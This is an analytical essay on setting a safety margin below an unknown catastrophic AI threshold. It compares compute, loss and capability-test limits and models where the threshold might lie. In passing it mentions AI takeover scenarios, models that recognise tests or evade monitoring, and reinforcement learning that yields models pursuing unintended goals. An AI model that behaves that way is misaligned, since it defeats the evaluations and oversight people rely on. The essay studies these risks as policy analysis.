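# How wide a safety margin to keep when the location of a catastrophic AI threshold is unknown

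## The case for stopping well short of a danger nobody can locate

AI companies train each generation of models to do more than the one before. Some researchers think that this process, if it goes on long enough, will produce a system that people cannot control and that could kill them or permanently take power from them. These researchers disagree about how likely that is and how soon it might happen, but many of them conclude that developers should stop well short of the danger because nobody knows at what level of capability it would arise.

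By late 2026 the argument had reached the general press. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, called for a pause in AI development now in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), arguing that the main disputes about AI safety will stay open until it is too late to change course. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, asked in November for a pause in training the most capable models.

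The *threshold* is the level of AI capability, or of a stand-in such as training computation, beyond which a catastrophe follows. The *limit* is the level at which a rule requires developers to stop. The *safety margin* is the distance between the limit and the median estimate of the threshold, which is the level that the threshold is equally likely to be above or below. A government has to choose the limit without knowing where the threshold is.

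### Driving through fog

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compared the problem to driving in fog when you know there is a cliff ahead but have almost no idea how far away it is. The team wrote that the correct decision is to slam on the brakes. Scher (2025), a member of the team, had used the same comparison that summer in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describing a car that gets closer to the edge every second while its driver can't see the edge.

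The team was defending a proposed cap on training computation in a draft international agreement. (The proposal's word for the cap is "threshold", which is easily confused with the danger point.) It wanted the world to have the most advanced AI it could without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk. A cap set too low would sacrifice a great deal of value, and one set too high would be very dangerous, but "nobody knows" how high is too high. The team believed that the best models of the day were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense and hoped that the danger point lay above them, but it could not say how far above. So it recommended holding AI below the existing frontier as a precaution.

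*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies the same reasoning. Its first article would ban the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It would also ban activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, citing uncertainty about when further progress would produce it.

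AI developers did not slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer. No catastrophe has followed so far, so the recent advances did not cross the threshold. This is only weak evidence of where the threshold lies, because developers would have seen the same result whether they were just short of it or still far away.

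### What the argument assumes

The case for a wide safety margin depends on there being a threshold. If AI grew more harmful little by little, governments could watch the damage mount and stop when it outweighed the benefits, so a margin would matter much less. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses nuclear fission to show how gradual change can produce a threshold. A splitting atom releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. As long as each neutron leads on average to fewer than one more, the reaction dies out. Adding a little uranium can push the average above one, and the reaction then runs away, although the individual collisions are no different from before. AI systems that build better AI systems would form a similar feedback loop.

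Fission shows that such edges are possible, but it is not evidence that AI development has one. The argument for a margin doesn't need anything as abrupt as a chain reaction, because people could lose the ability to respond past some point even if developers approached it slowly. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and a system could come to meet that definition gradually.

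That is the premise of irreversibility, and it distinguishes this problem from ordinary regulation more than any other premise does. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of the MIRI proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that humanity could probably survive other grave dangers, such as economic upheaval, war, engineered pathogens and police states. AI capable of permanently disempowering people, they argue, would leave nobody able to repair the mistake. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares, compares the first superintelligence to a space probe, which works or fails once it has left the ground. On this view, job losses and faked videos might do serious harm, but people can fix them afterwards.

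Because crossing the AI threshold would be irreversible, it also can't be located by testing past it, which is the usual way of finding a limit. An engineer setting a bridge's weight limit, for example, can load a beam in a workshop until it snaps, then allow a fraction of that load on the road.

The If Anyone Builds It page on critical thresholds says that a model three or four times larger might be enough to cross one, or that it might take an entirely different design and a decade of scientific work. The threshold is hard to locate partly because capabilities may jump rather than improve gradually. The commentary on the If Anyone Builds It treaty adds a pessimistic guess that the situation may not get much clearer before it is too late. A short stop would be an easy choice if the uncertainty were certain to clear up in a year, but if it will never clear up while development is stopped,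 decision-makers have to choose how long to stop.

The last assumption, easy to miss in the image of a driver braking in fog, is that the harm from stopping is bearable. The driver only arrives late. What the world would lose by halting AI is much less clear, and proponents and critics disagree most about this. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would sacrifice beneficial capabilities, create some new openings for authoritarian rule, give up America's technological lead, leak sensitive information through inspections, and cause losses to industry and financial markets. They think racing ahead is worse. On Hendrycks's panel, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", as quoted by Constantin. Those harms come from enforcing a limit, wherever it is set.

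Other critics worry that a stop would never end. In the pseudonymous forum essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction. There, wolajacy attributes the speed of AI progress to investment and argues that lost momentum will be hard to regain, so a pause probably means an AI winter in which the field advances only as computer chips slowly improve. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear baffling. She argues that if the technology is so good, people are unlikely to forget about it for ever, and that the stakes of regulating too much are "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little.

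Grace seems right on the narrow point about permanence, because an AI winter in which chips keep improving would be a long delay rather than an end. But a long delay can still do serious harm, particularly to people who would die waiting for a treatment, and "minuscule" is a claim about relative size that needs numbers to support it. Scher and colleagues, who propose a halt, want it to last until researchers can make AI reliably share human aims, which they say could take decades.

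Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, can test whether the conclusion follows from the premises. It can't establish whether the cliff exists or whether anyone could climb back up it, because those are questions about AI and institutions. Not knowing where the edge is isn't, by itself, enough reason for a driver to stop. Someone who thinks the cliff could be anywhere in the next thousand kilometres, and who has a dying passenger in the back seat, will probably keep going for a while. How far to go depends on the chance of meeting the edge in the next stretch, how bad the fall is and what the passenger loses by waiting. Decision theory can also test whether the losses from stopping are tolerable, because that means comparing quantities, and it can turn "well short" into a distance, which the image of the cliff alone can't do.

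### Risk and ambiguity

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes a taxi driver who proposes to jump a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. The choice is easy partly because the passenger knows the probability. Decision theorists call this a choice under *risk*, meaning that the outcome is uncertain but the odds are known.

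Häggström points out that releasing a powerful new AI model is different because nobody has reliable odds. This is *ambiguity*, uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Existing estimates show how large that uncertainty is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Irving says about 50%, but explains that the figure isn't meant to be precise and reflects basic debates that remain open. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. These estimates cover the danger as a whole and don't indicate at what point in AI development it lies.

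A small probability can be ambiguous too. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, three Manhattan Project physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They judged this very unlikely, but, as Häggström recounts, they warned at the end of their report that the argument was complex, that it lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and that more work was highly desirable. The project's leaders went ahead with the test even though they had reason to doubt the argument behind the estimate.

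Häggström thinks that developers have a greater duty of restraint under ambiguity, when they lack reliable odds, than under risk, when they have them. This isn't obvious, because odds that nobody trusts could as easily be too high as too low, and a person who averages over all the candidate odds gets a single number to act on, just as in the taxi. Others think that this averaging hides the uncertainty that should worry the driver. The two sides can agree on all the facts and still choose different margins.

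### The ten-step example

A toy case makes it possible to calculate those stopping places. Let AI capability grow in ten equal steps, with 0 as today's level. The threshold, T, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. A developer picks a limit, x, advances to it and stops. Each step gained is worth 1 unit. If the threshold turns out to lie below the limit, the developer crosses it on the way, forfeits every gain and loses a further L units:

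- value = x, if T is at or above x
- value = −L, if T is below x

L is 4 in the moderate case and 20 in the severe case. The median threshold is 5, so a limit of 3 leaves a safety margin of 2. The chance of crossing the threshold is x/10, the share of the range that lies below the limit x.

| Limit | Safety margin | Chance of crossing | Units kept if the threshold lies higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0% | 0 |
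| 3 | 2 | 30% | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 5 |
| 8 | −3 | 80% | 8 |

A developer who goes to the median estimate has a one-in-two chance of disaster, so even a good central guess doesn't replace a margin. But a margin can also rule out safe steps. If the developer stops at 3 and the threshold is at 8, the developer has given up five more steps that would have been safe. If the threshold is at 2, even this cautious limit is too high, and the result is a loss of 4 or 20.

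These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody has measured AI capability in steps of equal value, or shown that a threshold exists, let alone that it lies within ten steps. Even the severe loss is only twice the total benefit of all ten steps, whereas Häggström puts the harm of a catastrophe many orders of magnitude above the benefit of a product release. A loss in the thousands would outweigh everything else in the example. The example also assumes a single developer who chooses once, gets no warning along the way and never resumes after stopping.

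"Equally likely" is also a questionable way to express ignorance, because it assigns definite probabilities where none are known. If each step represents ten times as much training computation as the last, spreading the probability evenly over the steps puts a tenth of it in the final step. Spreading it evenly over the raw amount of computation puts about nine-tenths there, which makes stopping at 3 look absurdly cautious. Someone who knows nothing about the threshold's location has no reason to prefer either scale.

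Unlike the cliff in the image, the AI threshold may also move. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Safety research of this kind could make a level of capability survivable that previously was not. If it moved the whole range of possible thresholds outwards by two steps, the range would run from 2 to 12, with a median of 7. The developer could then advance from 3 to 5 with the same margin of 2 and the same 30% chance of crossing the threshold.

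This is a reason to slow down even for those who don't want to stop. Amodei wants capabilities to grow slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and considers a full pause both infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, accepts the aim but not the timetable. He expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, so he favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. In effect, they disagree about how fast safety work pushes the threshold outwards, which is as hard to observe as the threshold itself. If a developer moves from 3 to 5 because it believes research has pushed the threshold out by two steps, but the threshold hasn't moved, the chance of crossing it rises from 30% to 50%.

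## Choosing the quantity to limit

Nobody can measure capability in equal steps, as the ten-step example assumes, so a limit that companies could obey and inspectors could check has to use one of four main stand-ins. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Effective compute* adjusts that number for better algorithms, so that equal amounts mean roughly equal capability. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of its training. *Tested capabilities* are what the finished model can do in trials, such as breaking into a computer network.

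If a model may be dangerous as soon as it exists, its developer needs to know the value of the limited quantity before training it. That value also has to rise and fall with the danger, and a company with billions of dollars at stake shouldn't be able to change it without changing the model.

| Quantity | Available before training? | How well it follows danger | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the chips and the running time | Loosely, and worse each year | Hidden chips, better algorithms, more computing at the time of use |
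| Effective compute | Partly, because the adjustment is an estimate | Better than raw compute | Keeping new algorithms secret |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, as a close forecast | Misses gains from later training | Training that worsens the score but not the model |
| Tested capabilities | Only as a rough forecast | Most directly | Half-hearted testing, or a model that recognises the test |

### MIRI's compute limits

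The MIRI team would rather limit capabilities directly, but it chose compute because developers learn what an AI can do only after training it. The compute in a training run depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long, both of which an inspector can establish in advance. Caputo (2025) adds that large runs need so much scarce hardware and energy that regulators can see which companies are scaling up. Regulators can also use "scaling laws", which relate the size of a run to the resulting model's performance, to make a rough guess at how well future models will perform.

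Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. MIRI estimates that a run at the upper limit costs around a million dollars. The ban would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Neither model was quite at the frontier, even in 2025.

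Besides not knowing where the catastrophic threshold lay, the team had more specific reasons for setting the limit so low. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving substantial help to novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The agreement depends on a ban on AI research, which inspectors would struggle to enforce if many people had such a researcher. The team also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a more capable model.

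Ease of enforcement, by contrast, favored a higher limit, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000. The team gave this little weight. It put the lower limit at 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists wouldn't break the rules by accident.

The team describes the result as a gamble, and it would commit negotiators to two bets. The first is that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the algorithms that exist when the agreement begins. The second is that 10²² FLOP is too little even with algorithms improved illegally after that, which someone could use because nobody would monitor runs of that size. For runs between the two figures, monitors would allow only algorithms that predate the agreement.

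None of this determines a safety margin, because MIRI gives no median estimate of the threshold. Readers can determine only the ban's distance from existing models. The ban would leave a hundredfold margin for someone whose median estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a millionfold margin for someone whose median is 10³⁰ FLOP.

Existing laws set higher compute thresholds than MIRI's ban. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*), counts a model as "frontier" above 10²⁶. Developers may legally cross either threshold, but doing so brings duties such as assessing risks or publishing safety plans. The California law also addresses smaller harms than MIRI's ban does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues 2026)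 reports that the law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage. A commenter on MIRI's post suggested that political feasibility, with little safety analysis, had determined the legal thresholds, and the MIRI team agreed. Because the laws and the ban also have different purposes, the wide gap between them is poor evidence that MIRI is too cautious.

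### How a compute limit wears out

Suppose the median estimate of the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP with today's algorithms and the limit is 10²⁴, a margin of 100. Researchers then find ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the threshold after t years is 10²⁶/gᵗ FLOP, and it reaches the limit when gᵗ = 100. That gives

t = log 100 / log g

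MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that g is about 3, but notes that newer data show a faster trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and colleagues in December 2025, puts g at about 6.

| Margin at the start | Lasts, if g = 3 | Lasts, if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

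Each extra factor of ten in the margin adds the same fairly short amount of time. Some of that time passes during negotiations, before the limit applies. At the faster rate, two years of talks would shrink a hundredfold margin to less than threefold, and what remained would last about seven months.

The limit could be lowered every year to compensate, but a lower limit is harder to enforce. At the faster rate, it would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 2.8 × 10²² after two years. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. They would reach the reduced limit in about 20 days, and the team admits that it probably can't reliably monitor clusters that small. Another commenter thought 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence, and argued that no plan should depend on policing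 that amount of computing because nobody could do it.

MIRI's proposed agreement tries to keep g low by banning research. If the ban worked, g would stay close to 1 and the margin would last. The ban is therefore at least as important as the 10²⁴ limit, but it is much harder to verify, because ideas don't need the power and cooling that make large computing clusters detectable.

A compute line can become outdated quickly. On 4 December 2026, when California's line of 10²⁶ FLOP was little more than a year old, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training and calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend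 on verifying compute. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

McCandlish drew the same conclusion about the law, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ line alone would miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a 10²⁵ line since June, although it believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals and would therefore be affected more than most.

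David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts that threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models. Anthropic's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, weakens that comparison because the gap is less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models. The cost to small developers is a separate matter, and it does rise as the threshold falls.

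Limiting effective compute would account for algorithmic progress directly. If algorithms become six times as efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 6 × 10²⁴, so the same limit allows one-sixth as much raw compute. But researchers can estimate the adjustment only by comparing finished models, and the two published rates give correction factors of 9 and 36 after two years. Companies also keep their best algorithms secret, so a regulator would learn the right correction late, if at all.

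Training compute also doesn't cover everything that makes a model capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI put more effort into *post-training* for the newer model. In this stage, after a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to reason and carry out tasks. Users can also add capability after training. Giving a reasoning model a hundred times more computation to work out its answers commonly raises its score on a hard test from about 20% to 80%, and a limit on training would not account for that gain.

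### Limiting pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different scale, based on how well a language model predicts text. The model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and in pretraining it learns to predict each token from the ones before. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a *perplexity* of 4, equivalent to choosing between four equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both mean better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, so progress in prediction is what to track.

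OpenAI published its own loss figures to support the case. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the core of the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects more such abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be, and wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

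Developers can forecast loss well. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a project that publicly forecast a loss of 2.252 for a run of 10²³ FLOP about a month before the run finished. The actual loss was slightly lower. (That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two come from different texts.) A company could therefore know before starting a run whether the model was likely to cross a loss limit. Loss also takes account of better pretraining algorithms, which raw compute does not.

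Nobody can forecast which abilities arrive at which loss. MIRI had objected a year earlier that a loss figure means nothing by itself until someone ties it to real-world abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark, made when OpenAI published its graph, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on it. A developer may therefore know exactly what loss the next model will reach and still have no idea at what loss the threshold lies.

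Mowshowitz also points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. The models still improved enormously, almost entirely through post-training and the move to models that reason before answering. Someone who tracked only loss would have concluded that they had barely improved.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the first of three objections in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but argues that a limit based on loss would need to be combined with other measures. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, compares loss with Anthropic's internal index, which combines results from hundreds of tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss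 but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a much lower score, 137 against 149, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the stronger model.

The second objection is that a company can worsen a model's loss while barely reducing its capabilities. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it might still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that. Subtler cases are harder to judge, because a company can have honest reasons for training on unusual data or predicting several tokens at once.

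Even innocent choices distort the comparison between companies. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. If two models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, though they predict the passage equally well. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. This problem looks fixable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared set of texts, and measuring loss per character would remove the effect of tokens.

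Kaplan's last objection is that if pretraining were capped, companies would put more into *reinforcement learning*, the part of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of producing models that pursue something other than what their developers intended. Anthropic has thousands of these training tasks and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If so, a loss limit could let capability keep growing while making each unit of it more dangerous. In the ten-step example, this would move the threshold closer.

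Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how fast capability grows when loss is held fixed, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. In the ten-step example, if the frontier normally moves one step a year, a margin of 2 would last a little under four years (interval: 2.7 to 5.7 years). Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over, especially if post-training were the only permitted way to make progress and companies put all their resources into it.

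Larsen and colleagues raise the worse possibility that post-training alone might turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems without breaking the cap. They also worry about *overhang*, advances that companies have made but can't yet use. While the limit held, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once.

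Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, even in the crude form of training no model with a lower loss for the next few months. An overhang is harmful overall only if the later sprint does more harm than the delay did good, and companies can amend a flawed standard once they have one. That seems a fair case for a temporary slowdown, but it doesn't make loss a good scale for a lasting margin. Larsen and colleagues also think a durable slowdown needs other limits, and Pachocki's wording leaves room for them. Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

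### Buffers around capability tests

Tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, and most large developers already tie decisions to them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the developers' safety frameworks name capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as enabling people with only basic training to make a biological weapon. The frameworks call these points thresholds, but *trigger levels* is a clearer name here because it distinguishes the points companies choose from the point where catastrophe begins, which nobody chooses. According to Anterola and colleagues, eight of the twelve company policies that the evaluation group METR compared in 2025 set conditions for halting development.

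A test result can be wrong in several ways, most of which make a model look safer than it is. Scores depend on *elicitation*, the work that testers put into prompts and tools to bring out a model's best performance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* therefore gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on the same tests. Tests also have a ceiling, near which a much better model gets almost the same score. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once a standard exam for language models, contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that companies stopped publishing their MMLU results once scores levelled off at around 90%. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and Pachocki expects more of that as loss falls. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving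 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

The margin also has to cover how much a model improves between tests. To account for this, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Anthropic aimed to set its tests to give a warning a factor of six in effective compute before the trigger level. Growth between tests could use up a factor of four, leaving a factor of 1.5 for everything else, including further training while the tests were running. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a factor of 1.5 is less than three months of progress.

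In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It wanted early warnings to leave an "adequate" buffer but didn't specify the size. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both since rewritten their frameworks, and Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic's February 2026 version dropped its category for cyberattacks.

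A buffer set in months gives less protection when progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Since then, three months between tests has allowed as much growth as nearly six months did before.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is broader. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and must build in a safety margin. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out what a model can do, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. It must also allow for people bypassing or disabling safeguards, which Anthropic's factor of six did not address. But the Code requires only that the margin be appropriate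 and gives no figure or method for calculating one, so two signatories could keep very different margins.

Converting test results into harm adds an error that may be larger than any of these buffers. Anterola and colleagues tried to put the companies' trigger levels on one scale by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each would do. They started from an estimate of the world's annual cybercrime losses without AI's contribution, which was $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. The companies also define their levels differently. A model could reach OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's definition concerns what the model can do and DeepMind's concerns the extra harm that would follow.

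All these buffers are measured from a trigger level that somebody set. They can protect against a poor test or a quarter of fast progress. But if the catastrophic threshold is below the trigger level, a company could keep its full buffer, pass every test and already be past the threshold.

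## Stating what is known about where the threshold lies

To judge whether a company's trigger level is below the catastrophic threshold, a regulator needs some belief about where that threshold is. Since nobody knows the location, the regulator can calculate with a *location distribution*, which assigns a probability to each place where the threshold might lie. In the ten-step example, each step has a 10% chance of containing the threshold, T.

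A developer who has already reached some level needs to know the chance that the next small advance crosses the threshold, given that no earlier one did. This is the *hazard rate*. If F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies below x, and the density f(x) is the probability per step close to x, then

hazard rate at x = f(x) / (1 − F(x))

The denominator is the probability that the threshold is still ahead of the developer. In the ten-step example, the density is always 10% per step, but the denominator shrinks as the developer advances. From 0, the next full step has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. From 5, the denominator is 50%, so the chance is 10% divided by 50%, or 20%. From 8, the chance is 50%, and from 9, the next step is certain to cross the threshold.

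### Three shapes with the same average

An *exponential distribution* has no upper limit, and its hazard rate is constant. With a mean of 5, the rate is 1/5 per step. The chance of crossing the threshold in the next full step is 1 − e^(−1/5), or about 18%, whether the developer is at 0, 5 or 8.

The hazard can also fall with each safe step. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it will probably last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might persist, writes the law as an equation in which expected remaining life is a constant multiple of present age. The same equation works for distance. Suppose AI took five safe steps to reach today's level, and the expected distance left to the threshold always equals the distance already covered. The mean is again 5 steps from today, but the chance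 that the threshold lies more than x steps from today is now 25/(5 + x)².

| Distribution (mean 5) | Median | Next step crosses, from 0 | From 5 | From 8 | Threshold lies below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Exponential | 3.5 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 45% |
| Lindy | 2.1 | 31% | 17% | 14% | 61% |

Three people could therefore agree that the threshold is five steps away on average, yet estimate the chance of disaster with a limit of three steps at 30%, 45% and 61%. If they reached step eight without disaster, the person with the lowest initial estimate would have the most reason to stop.

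An even spread suits somebody who thinks AI must become catastrophic before some known point, perhaps the full automation of AI research, but can't narrow it down further. The exponential suits somebody who sees no landmarks, so that a step of a given size is equally risky wherever it starts. The Lindy curve suits somebody who suspects that AI may be safe in general and would count every uneventful advance as evidence of that. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026), an economic model of unknown thresholds in climate change and pandemics, excludes this last belief by assuming that the hazard never falls as the world enters untried territory. That assumption seems more natural for AI if the danger comes from capability itself, since a more capable system has more ways of doing harm. But it is still an assumption, and the table shows how much depends on it.

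All three rows are based on the assumption that a threshold exists. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that there is none can spread the other 70% evenly over the ten steps. The chance that the next step crosses the threshold is then 7% from 0, 11% from 5 and only 16% from 8, because a developer who has come that far safely has good reason to think there is no threshold. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) similarly suggests that the probability of a tipping point beyond any temperature the world will reach can be read as the chance that there is no tipping point.

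### What a clean record shows

Suppose the developer reaches 4 and nothing happens. If a crossing would have been obvious at once, the threshold can't be anywhere between 0 and 4. It is now equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 10, with a median of 7. A threshold at 5 was as likely as one at 9 before the advance, and it still is. The developer has ruled out the ground covered and learned nothing more about the ground ahead. (If the catastrophe follows only after a delay, a quiet spell doesn't fully clear even the ground covered.)

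Lemoine and Traeger build this kind of learning into their climate model. They assume the tipping point is equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest one already reached and an upper bound, so each safe rise makes the next one more dangerous. Their main upper bound is 4.27°C of warming, and they also try bounds from 3°C to 9°C. By their formula, warming half a degree beyond the 2005 level has a 14% chance of crossing the tipping point with the main bound, 22% with the lowest and 6% with the highest. The estimate of immediate danger therefore depends heavily on the upper bound, which is in the part of the range that people have explored least.

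Safe experience can be reassuring when the starting belief already links a safe beginning with a distant threshold. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be treacherous, with a 40% chance of catastrophe at every step, or fairly benign, with a 2% chance. The chance of catastrophe at the next step is then 21%. After five safe steps, the probability that AI is treacherous drops to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe at the next step drops to 5%. The five steps have still only ruled out a threshold within the steps already taken. Someone who initially spread the threshold's probability evenly over its possible locations would be more worried after the same five steps.

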